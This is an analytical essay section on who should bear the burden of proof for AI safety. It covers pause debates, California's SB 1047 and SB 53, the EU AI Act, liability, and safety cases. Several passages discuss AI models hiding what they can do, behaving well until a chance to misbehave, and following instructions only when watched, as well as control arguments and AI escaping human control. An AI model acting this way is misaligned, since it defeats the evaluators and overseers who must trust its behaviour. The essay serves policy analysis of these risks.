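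Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, would apply Cowen's agnosticism to almost any technology, including the AI of the next few years, but not to AI above some threshold of intelligence. Beyond that point, he thinks most outcomes are bad even if many details of the forecast are wrong. This is the small-target argument, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote widely read forecasts of AI progress, disliked the choice between stopping and going ahead. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he proposed an alignment programme something like the American one that produced Covid vaccines at great speed.

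### Developers know the most

In May 2023 Cowen put the burden of proof on people who fear AI will destroy humanity. The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) reports his view that they need to make a more convincing case. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had already described this kind of dispute as "null hypothesis football", in which each side assumes it is right until the other convinces it.

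*Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), also published as *Shifting the burden of proof*, gives reasons for choosing a side. Akash, a writer on AI policy, was worried that some of the people running evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model, assumed a model was safe if they found nothing wrong with it. He had heard people say that companies should be free to release a model as long as ARC, an independent testing group, couldn't find a problem.

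Akash thought the developer should have to show that the model was safe, and a government body or one it approved should review the evidence. He argued that the possible harm is far greater than the benefit of having AI a few years earlier. He also doubted that evaluators could ever detect every danger, especially in a model that had reasons to hide what it could do. His most distinctive argument was that developers have more money and expertise than outside testers, and better access to their own models, so putting the burden on testers means the side with less information has to produce the evidence. Drug companies already carry this burden in the United States, and he wanted something similar for AI.

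The history of leaded petrol supports him, since critics there had to prove harm with data that the industry controlled. GPT-4 is a smaller example. According to Mowshowitz, ARC tested whether the model could pursue goals and choose its own tasks. OpenAI then gave it more capabilities. Two weeks after release, the company added plug-ins, which connect the model to other software. People were soon using GPT-4 to run agents that set their own subtasks. The testers hadn't examined the system the public ended up with. A developer who bore the burden of proof would have had to repeat the tests or explain why the changes didn't matter.

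Developers' knowledge and resources are a reason to make them produce evidence, but they aren't enough to show that a lack of evidence should stop a release. A government could require companies to hand over their models and test results while presuming that the models were safe. To justify presuming danger, Akash needs his claims about the size of the harm and the weakness of the tests, which are the claims his opponents dispute.

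In March 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took a similar position. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) makes developers and others who put AI into use responsible for proving that their systems are trustworthy and perform as claimed. The agency also quoted campaigners who wanted companies to prove that their products aren't harmful, which is harder because a system can perform exactly as claimed and still cause harm that the claims didn't cover.

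### Proof or evidence

One commenter told Akash that if he wanted to ban AI, he should say so. The commenter argued that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so requiring one would stop all AI development. Officials might avoid this by accepting something easier, which could have little to do with safety. They might ask for a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to prepare, or for proof of something narrow, such as that a chatbot will never use a racial slur.

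This is a good objection to the wording, and Akash had partly anticipated it. He had admitted that nobody could yet say what evidence would be enough, and he put the chance of the United States adopting such a system and running it well at no more than 50 per cent. One standard he suggested was that researchers should understand almost completely how a model makes its decisions. No developer could have met that standard in 2023, so his rule would in effect have banned the most capable models until research improved. People who believe those models could kill everyone may be happy with that, but they should admit that the rule amounts to a ban.

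Another commenter preferred the term "burden of evidence", because "proof" suggests certainty. He expected a developer to report that it had spent a certain amount on red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and had found no problems. The change of term is sensible, since courts and drug regulators make decisions without certainty. But his example only makes the developer pay for the search. It keeps the rule that Akash was attacking, under which a model is safe if the testers find nothing, and Thiokol could have met a similar rule before the Challenger launch by reporting 24 successful flights.

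A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety if the test was likely to find a problem. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a safe model always passes. If the test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to about 1.1 per cent. If it detects 20 per cent, a pass reduces the chance only to about 8.2 per cent. A developer should therefore have to show how reliably its tests detect dangerous models, as well as what they found.

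A commenter passed on the worry that checking a capable model for deception could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive, because the tester has to outwit the model. If regulators accepted only tests of behaviour, companies might focus on passing them and neglect better training methods. Akash replied that regulators should be flexible and accept evidence about how a developer trained the model.

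The commenters also disagreed about which industry to copy. One thought the American drug regulator was a poor example because it has kept safe and useful medicines from patients, and suggested aviation, where people widely admire the safety rules. Somebody replied that the tradeoff is easier in aviation, where excessive caution mostly costs money, whereas delaying a good drug leads to deaths. If AI turns out to be as beneficial as its supporters hope, an AI regulator will face the same complaints as the drug regulator.

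### Two burdens

Later in 2023, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether to pause AI. One campaigner wrote that she wanted to shift the burden of proof to its rightful place, the AI companies. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, asked why it belonged there. He said that for almost every technology in history, people had let inventors go ahead and had added controls after seeing the harm, and that even American drug companies didn't have to prove safety until 1938. He thought people would have lost a great deal of innovation if inventors had always needed permission.

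This is mostly right as a description of history. But Barnett's examples were DDT (a pesticide), PCBs (industrial chemicals), asbestos and leaded petrol, all of which did enormous damage before people controlled them. Leaded petrol in particular is a reason to doubt that waiting for visible harm is a good general rule.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, answered that letting the people best able to demonstrate safety leave the job to everyone else would be a bad incentive. Western countries make builders and manufacturers certify houses, bridges, electrical goods and toys. Barnett replied that governments based those rules on decades of experience with each product. Manheim said that modern engineers are expected to identify risks before they build, and that companies can be liable for ignoring a known danger even if no regulation covers it.

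Both had a point. Inspectors can certify a bridge because engineers know why bridges collapse, and they learned much of this from bridges that did. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. This weakens the comparison with bridges, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, and it makes waiting for that experience more dangerous if humanity might not recover from the first accident.

A third participant said that asking people to show why AI differs from other technologies was like asking why transporting dragons differs from transporting cattle, when dragons are huge, fly and breathe fire. Barnett accepted this but said it supported his position, because someone who lists these facts is meeting their own burden of proof with good evidence that dragons are dangerous, not shifting the burden to the dragons' owner. He thought the evidence about AI was much more abstract.

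Another participant then suggested splitting the burden. Critics should first have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and then each developer should have to show that its particular system is safe. The participant used nuclear weapons as an example. Someone who has never heard of them could reasonably ask for an argument before worrying about a machine that uses refined ore. But once physicists had given that argument, there was no need to wait for Hiroshima before requiring the weapons' builders to show that an accident was unlikely.

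Barnett said this made sense. The arrangement is the same as in Ann and Ben's dispute over the loan, and it also deals with Cowen's printing press example. Gutenberg's critics couldn't have described a plausible way for a press to kill everyone, so he would never have had to prove that it was safe.

The arrangement still needs a standard of proof for the critics. If they have to show actual harm, the rule becomes Kehoe's. If a bare possibility is enough, it becomes the strong precautionary principle, and a single physicist's mention of strangelets would have required Brookhaven to prove its collider safe. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, suggested something in between in a comment republished by Marginal Revolution (2023). He said he had written a paper to establish the danger of AI that seeks power as "a credible scientific hypothesis". He thought most people who found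 it credible would agree that investigating it further should be a priority. He admitted that researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one that had passed peer review.

The participant who proposed splitting the burden of proof thought surveys had already satisfied the critics' share. Mowshowitz quotes one in which 48 per cent of 738 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions and may be wrong. Still, when nearly half of those surveyed think their own work has a real chance of ending in disaster, it seems reasonable to ask them for more than reassurance.

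Barnett also objected that a general pause would require developers to prove that AI as a whole can be safe, while a regulator examining each new model would ask only about that model. A pause would probably also stop harmless products. Manheim thought the distinction between a pause and licensing was mostly one of wording, because a pause that exempts developers who can show safety works the same way as a licence that requires them to show it. He is right in principle, but a licence needs officials and an agreed test, and a developer can't qualify for an exemption until someone has decided what it has to show.

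### The costs of waiting

Opponents of the letter usually raised several objections at once. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, stated one of them strongly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

A rough calculation shows how much weight the deaths caused by delay should get. About 60 million people die each year. If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a six-month delay would lead to 30 million deaths. That is just under 0.4 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.4 of a percentage point. The reduction needed is smaller if AI's benefits are more realistic or if future generations are counted.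 Bostrom once concluded that reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The proposed pause would also have delayed useful products less than many critics assumed. Cowen asked what would happen to small projects that might be curing cancer, and Mowshowitz pointed out that they could have carried on, since the pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It is less clear whether six months would have reduced the danger at all. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, joked that six months might not be long enough to save civilisation but was just long enough for academics to publish papers about GPT-4 before the next model came out. Companies could also have spent the time buying computer chips and then trained a much larger model than they otherwise would have, and a longer pause could have made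 that jump bigger.

Cowen's objection about China is a version of a wider worry that only careful developers will stop. Mowshowitz replied that at most three groups could train something more powerful than GPT-4 within six months: Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI with its partner Microsoft. All are American, so he didn't expect a short pause to shorten the United States' lead by anything like six months. He also thought Cowen was too quick to assume that rivals always cheat on agreements. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly often have good reasons to keep their word.

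His reply works much better for a six-month pause than for a ten-year ban, which would give many more groups time to catch up. For a long ban, supporters need an agreement that other countries can check. Alexander also argued that winning the AI race would be worth less than people think. If AI suddenly began to improve itself very quickly, the winner would probably die along with everyone else. If it improved gradually, the losers could copy the leader and catch up. This seems to underrate a temporary lead, because a country could gain a lot from being a year ahead even if others later caught up.

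The remaining objection is that a permission rule protects the companies that already dominate the market. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, also from 2023, Andreessen compared campaigners for AI rules to supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drinking was harmful, and bootleggers because they made money from illegal alcohol. He suspected that some heads of AI companies were like the bootleggers and hoped regulation would keep out competitors.

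This can happen, and the six-thousand-page safety document is an example. But the letter's signatories wanted to restrict the most expensive training runs, which hardly any small company could afford, so in 2023 the pause would have fallen almost entirely on the dominant companies. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed limit would restrict more small developers, so officials would have to raise it over time. They could do that safely only if they had learned that models at the old limit were harmless.

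### A danger that isn't small

In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, flatly denies that it is asking for provable safety. Some people assume that anyone who wants to stop AI development must be asking for certainty. Aaronson described Yudkowsky's followers as people who would call it safe to scale AI up only when researchers understand it well enough to explain its safety mathematically.

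MIRI thinks a proof of this kind is probably impossible, because a proof about a system is only as good as its assumptions about the world. Its example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't alter a particular memory cell. But the program can disturb that cell electrically, without writing to it, by rapidly changing the cells on either side. The proof fails because real transistors don't behave like the ideal ones in the diagram.

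The institute also says that it approves of justified risks. It asks people to stop because, it claims, building superintelligence with today's knowledge will lead to disaster, not because nobody can rule out a small chance of one. It compares AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with a faulty seat belt.

MIRI's case falls outside the "default unsafe" rule because MIRI claims to know what will happen. It has therefore accepted the burden of proof, and at a high standard, whereas Miles can admit that he doesn't know and still refuse to go ahead. If somebody showed that disaster wasn't coming, or even that the outcome was uncertain, MIRI's argument would fail but Miles's would still stand. The two arguments also lead to different demands, since a better test at the point of release won't satisfy someone who believes that disaster is coming.

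### From a pause to a prohibition

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has collected more than 134,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is narrower than the 2023 letter, which covered every system above the level of GPT-4, but stricter, because the ban has no end date.

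The statement is clearer than Miles about who has to be convinced. Scientists as a group judge the evidence, so neither a company's own engineers nor a single stubborn critic could settle the matter. But expert consensus can be wrong. Most of the public health officials at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, for example, opposed a ban. Scientists may also disagree about what would count as safe, and the ban would then continue even if the evidence were quite good.

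Public support is a separate test from scientific consensus, and the two can conflict. Barnett had used the example of genetically modified food to argue against democratic approval of technology. Scientists broadly agree that the food is safe, but in a survey of 20 countries, people who thought it unsafe outnumbered those who thought it safe almost everywhere. In Spain, 47 per cent thought it unsafe and 13 per cent thought it safe. A rule that required both scientific consensus and public support would have kept the food out of many countries. That looks like a mistake if safety is all that matters, but if people also have a right to decide which risks they run, their refusal counts for something even when they misjudge the risk.

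## California's SB 1047 and later AI laws

No government imposed the pause that the 2023 letter had asked for. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a narrower measure, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to vouch for the models' safety. The legislature repeatedly changed what developers had to show before it passed the bill, and the governor then vetoed it.

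### Certifying a model before it exists

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time. It also covered models likely to perform as well. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

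A model had a hazardous capability if it could make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks that did $500 million in damage. The definition also covered a model that could do that much damage by itself, through acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for what other people might do to the model after training. It then had to send its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

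A developer could also rely on someone else's work by showing that its model would be weaker than one that already had a determination. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which discusses a later version of the bill, notes that only the developers of the most powerful models would have had to argue from scratch. That seems sensible if nobody knows at what point dangerous abilities will appear.

The bill resembled Miles's rule in that the developer had to show that its model was safe, but a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model. It had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and test the model after training. It could even release a model it knew to be hazardous, as long as its safeguards left no "unreasonable risk" of a disaster. Developers didn't need permission from the Frontier Model Division, which reviewed their certificates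 and advised the state's Attorney General, who could sue. So the burden of proof determined which duties a developer had, and a developer that failed to meet it could often still go ahead.

### From assurance to care

By June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had made the determination an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer that wanted one had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. Accountants use the same phrase for the high but incomplete confidence an audit should give. The legislature clarified in a definition that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". It also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

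The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but couldn't train it until they knew. The Chamber was wrong that they couldn't train it, since a developer without an exemption could go ahead if it took the required precautions. But it had a good point about the difficulty of knowing beforehand whether a model qualified, because developers can't learn much from tests about a model that doesn't exist yet.

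In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption. It also saw little sense in exempting some models above a certain size when the bill assumed that all of them were inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model would therefore need a safety plan that gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of disaster.

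The committee also noticed that the bill only required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which might mean no more than trying not to, so it replaced this with a prohibition. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model. This was the closest the bill came to a "default unsafe" rule, because a developer without a certificate would have had to wait. The committee denied that it was creating a state licensing regime. That was strictly correct, since the auditors wouldn't have been officials, but the effect on a company waiting for its certificate might have been much the same.

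The August amendments removed most of this. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", abolished the Frontier Model Division and dropped the criminal penalties for perjury. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in accident law: the care a sensible person would take in the same situation. A surgeon can take reasonable care and still lose the patient. The developer's main duty was therefore to act carefully, and it no longer had to give assurance about how the model would turn out.

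Under the final text of SB 1047, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of its rivals. The comparison with rivals is a weakness, because if every company tested its models badly, each would look normal.

Developers still had to collect evidence. Before using a model for anything beyond training and testing, a developer had to assess whether it could cause a disaster and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. This rule covered a company's internal use of a new model, whereas its equivalent in the February version had covered only commercial, public or widespread use. Independent auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, but their approval was no longer a condition of release. A developer didn't have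 to state that it had complied until 30 days after it first used or released the model.

The final text still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. But if a company had released one with poor evidence of its safety, the Attorney General would have had to sue and meet the usual burden of proof. The main fines applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mowshowitz wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would have to "prove" anything, which was true for developers.

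The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day.

### Whether a model can be safe apart from its uses

Supporters thought the bill required very little. The Assembly committee said developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments, and called these assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that governments would almost certainly be too late if they waited for actual harm before regulating the most advanced systems.

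Some of the opposition was careless. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents misdescribed how confident a developer had to be, what counted as perjury and what the shutdown rule covered. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, made a better objection when he wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", as reported by the European Audiovisual Observatory. There were few agreed tests for whether a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, but the lack of tests is also a reason to worry about releasing such a model.

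The most important objection was that nobody can certify a general-purpose model apart from its uses. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The maker of the motor can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. The Chamber of Commerce thought that the person who intended the harm should be liable for it.

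The bill covered only a few kinds of disaster, however, and never required a model to be harmless in every use. A developer can sometimes rule out those disasters regardless of who uses the model. For example, a model that knows no virology can't give much help with making a new virus. The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A motor would easily pass a similar test, since it adds very little to a bomb.

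Ng's objection works better for abilities that are both useful and dangerous. A model that is good at finding software faults can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says AI models have since found and exploited faults that nobody knew about. The developer of such a model could hardly have "excluded the possibility" of a hazardous capability. It could only have shown that its safeguards were good enough, which depends on who can use the model and for what. The legislature was therefore right to change the question from what a model could do to how much risk it posed, although the second question is harder to answer.

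Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a further problem, because other people can retrain those models. The Assembly committee noted that GPT-4 reportedly learned from about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while according to OpenAI, further training on as few as 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, can start to change how a model behaves. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The bill held the original developer responsible until someone else had retrained the model with nearly a third of the computing power that made a new model subject to the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety after any amount of retraining up to that limit.

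A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse changes like these, but Meta couldn't once people had downloaded its models. Supporters of open models took this as a reason to lighten the original developer's duty. It could equally be a reason not to publish a model that would be very dangerous after a little retraining.

The objection doesn't cover the danger that worries Miles most, an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. In that case there may be no user who intended harm, and the damage could begin before the model has customers.

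### The governor's reasons

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He could be right, but that is an argument for a wider law, not for leaving the large models unchecked.

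He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This would be a good criticism of a law about hospital software or credit scoring. But if someone might use a model to attack a power station, that danger remains even if most people use it to write letters. The attacker chooses the setting, so the developer has to consider such uses before release.

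Newsom's last reason was that rules should be based on scientific evidence and on how AI's abilities were actually developing, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". In effect, he wanted somebody to demonstrate a danger before the state put duties on developers. This can be a sensible first step, and it resembles the split burden that people had proposed in the debate about a pause. But it is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe unless tests can reveal the danger first. The final bill would have required developers to run those tests.

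Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement released by the California Senate. Newsom then asked a group of experts to draft a policy for the most capable models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### Releasing a model after showing nothing

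For the "default unsafe" argument, the important question about the laws that followed is whether they let a developer release a model without showing anything about its safety.

California largely lets developers release powerful AI models without first proving them safe, provided they disclose what they have done. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt after SB 1047, in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. A company that publishes nothing, or lies, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But officials cannot block a release just because the published evidence is weak.

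Ziosi and colleagues give the best defence of this approach. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 leaves companies to manage the risks, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Akash had also argued that developers know the most, but he wanted them to wait for approval. California accepted his point about developers' knowledge but kept the presumption that a company may go ahead.

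A law like SB 53 would have made it harder for the makers of leaded petrol to keep their data to themselves in 1925, but it wouldn't have taken the fuel off the market. Ziosi and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53, and want California to get better at evaluating models and collecting incident reports.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, developers will have to disclose their precautions but won't have to convince anyone that those precautions are adequate.

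Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach and adds independent audits, which should make it harder for a company to claim precautions it hasn't taken. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety plan could give a good report to a company with a poor plan. An audit places the burden of proving safety on the developer only if the auditor examines how dangerous the model is and the developer can't release it without a satisfactory result.

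The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Unless the developer can show that its model is an exception, it has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. As in the first version of SB 1047, a developer that can't prove its model harmless takes on extra duties but may still release it.

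The European Commission, which enforces these rules, doesn't approve such models in advance. But a developer that hasn't evaluated its model is breaking the law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of 20 billion euros, that is 600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These penalties are a much more serious threat than a million-dollar fine. But they still apply after release, and if the developer has completed the required paperwork, the Commission needs substantial grounds for concern before it can demand more.

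### Paying for the harm afterwards

Courts offer another way to put the burden on developers without making them get permission. In an ordinary accident case, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless. For a few activities that American courts consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives, the defendant is liable even if it was careful, and the victim only has to prove that the activity caused the harm.

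Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed treating powerful AI in a similar way. The law would count a system as abnormally dangerous unless its developer had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The developer could still release a system without one, but would have to pay for any damage it caused, even if the developer had been careful. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to produce the evidence, and no official would have to decide in advance how much was enough.

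This could work well for harm a company can afford to pay for. It might also bring in insurers, who did much to make electricity safe and would want to see the evidence before covering a developer. Victims might still struggle to show which system had harmed them, which is presumably why the final version of SB 1047 required developers to make their models' actions traceable.

Liability doesn't deter a company enough when the damage it could cause is far greater than its wealth. Suppose a firm worth a trillion dollars takes a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 trillion dollars of damage. The average harm is a trillion dollars, but the firm can't pay more than it owns, so its average payment is at most 10 billion. If the release would earn it 20 billion, the risk looks profitable. Liability would also fail if the damage killed everyone, since nobody could sue.

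Compulsory insurance would help a little, but insurers can also run out of money, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested a better remedy. When an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, a court could make the developer pay extra for the risk it took. The developer would then bear some of the cost while it could still pay. But this works only if small accidents come first. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, only a rule that applies before release, or before training, can prevent it.

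### Proposals for a federal rule

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, called for "more serious and binding regulation" in an essay reported by Turan (2026). He compared the most capable AI models to aircraft and wanted an agency like the one that regulates American aviation. The models would have to undergo tests and audits, and the US government could block or reverse the release of any that didn't meet high safety standards, a power that California had declined to take.

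Under this proposal, a company could not release a model without showing some evidence that it was safe. Officials might approve any model that didn't fail a test, which is the rule Akash attacked, or they might require a convincing case that the model is safe. An AI agency might have to begin with tests and require stronger evidence as the science improved.

Andreessen would probably see any company head who asks for regulation as a "bootlegger" who stands to profit from it, but this rule would also let officials stop Anthropic's own releases, and SB 53 doesn't. Amodei also worried about timing, saying that AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

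OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026). President Donald Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

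Nobody can enforce the accord in court. An outside auditor could still be useful, especially if the company publishes the auditor's findings. But a signatory that ignored a bad audit and released the model would only be breaking a promise, unless it also violated one of the state laws. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with how to regulate these systems, and they hoped California's experience would give it some evidence.

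## AI developers' own safety rules

No American law requires developers to prove that a powerful model is safe before they train or release it, so companies mostly follow their own rules. Since 2025, some of those rules have moved towards Miles's position. OpenAI now argues that developers should show that their safeguards are good enough before they build more powerful systems. How strict this standard is depends on what evidence it accepts.

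### What goes into a safety case

The most developed answer is the safety case, which Aguirre also wanted courts to look for. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the test results make a disaster unlikely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so the developer doesn't have to claim certainty, but somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable.

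*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into six steps. Suppose a company wants to sell a model that writes letters and answers questions for small businesses. The company and its estimates are imaginary.

1. The company describes the whole system and what it plans to do with it. It will sell access for one year and run the model on its own servers, with a filter that blocks some answers.
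2. It lists the outcomes it must prevent. A customer might use the model to make a biological weapon or to shut down a power grid, or the model might cause a disaster by pursuing aims of its own.
3. It defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody will steal the model.
4. It divides the system into parts that are small enough to analyse, such as one copy of the model with its filter.
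5. It argues that no part is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. It argues that the parts are also unlikely to cause one together, for instance when thousands of copies work on related tasks.

The company's main claim is that the chance of a catastrophe during the year is below 0.1 per cent, the threshold Clymer and colleagues use as an example. To support it, the company needs a smaller claim about each of the three outcomes.

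The company uses an inability argument for the biological weapon, which says that the model couldn't help make one however hard anyone tried. Specialists work out how somebody might use the model to make a weapon, then design substitute tasks that need the same skills. The company trains a copy of the model to do those tasks, and the copy still fails. The company puts the chance of the model being used to make such a weapon at 0.02 per cent. But the specialists may have missed an approach that a determined customer would find, and customers may connect the model to other software that makes it more capable.

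For the power grid, it uses a control argument, which is the claim that the safeguards around a capable system will prevent the disaster. It puts the chance of disaster at 0.03 per cent.

For the model's own aims, the company uses a trustworthiness argument, which says that the model might be able to cause a disaster but reliably behaves as its makers intend. The evidence is that testers put the model in a wide range of situations and it followed the rules in all of them. The company puts the chance at 0.04 per cent. However, real customers will create situations that the testers never tried, and a very rare request might set off terrible behaviour. The model could also be behaving well only until it gets a better opportunity to misbehave.

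Clymer and colleagues also describe the deference argument, which relies on trustworthy AI advisers' assessment that the system is safe. The company leaves this argument out because it can't show that its AI advisers are trustworthy.

The three estimates add up to 0.09 per cent, so the company just meets the threshold. But as with the colliders, a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the figure it produces. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the substitute tasks don't measure the ability to make a weapon, and that if they don't, the chance of a weapon is 5 per cent. That adds about 0.05 per cent to the total, and the company fails.

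Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also hear a "risk case", the best available argument that the system is dangerous. Kent wanted a devil's advocate to play a similar role for the colliders. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after approval and to withdraw it if new evidence undermines the safety case. If somebody stole the imaginary company's model in March, the company's assumption about theft would be false, and its approval should end in March rather than December.

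Clymer and colleagues rated their examples of safety arguments by how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None of the examples got full marks on all three. They expect developers to rely mainly on inability arguments at first and to need the other kinds as AI improves. An inability argument, which claims that a model can't do something dangerous, is probably the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. But it fails once the model has the dangerous ability, however much testing improves.

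### Affirmative safety

A safety case only presents evidence, so a company could write a bad one and go ahead anyway. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk. A developer could not build or release a system until it had shown that the risks from its work stay below those limits. Finding no evidence of danger would not meet this requirement.

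They suggest illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These figures need a unit, because if 1 in 100,000 is the limit for each model and companies release 50 models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year. Shuttle managers also gave 1 in 100,000 as the risk of losing a spacecraft, and AI developers have even less of a track record on which to base that figure.

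Wasil and colleagues want evidence about a model's behavior, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. They suggest testing the developer's tools before anyone relies on them. Researchers would prepare 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when there are signs that someone is watching. All 100 give identical answers in the test, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. This seems an excellent idea, but in 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from research into the detailed workings of networks that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

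The writer Akash Wasil complained in 2023 that evaluators treated a model as safe if they found nothing wrong with it. Others criticised the safety policies that AI companies began to publish that year for the same reason. Under a typical policy, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if it finds them. If it finds none, it carries on, so anyone who suspects a danger has to come up with a test that reveals it.

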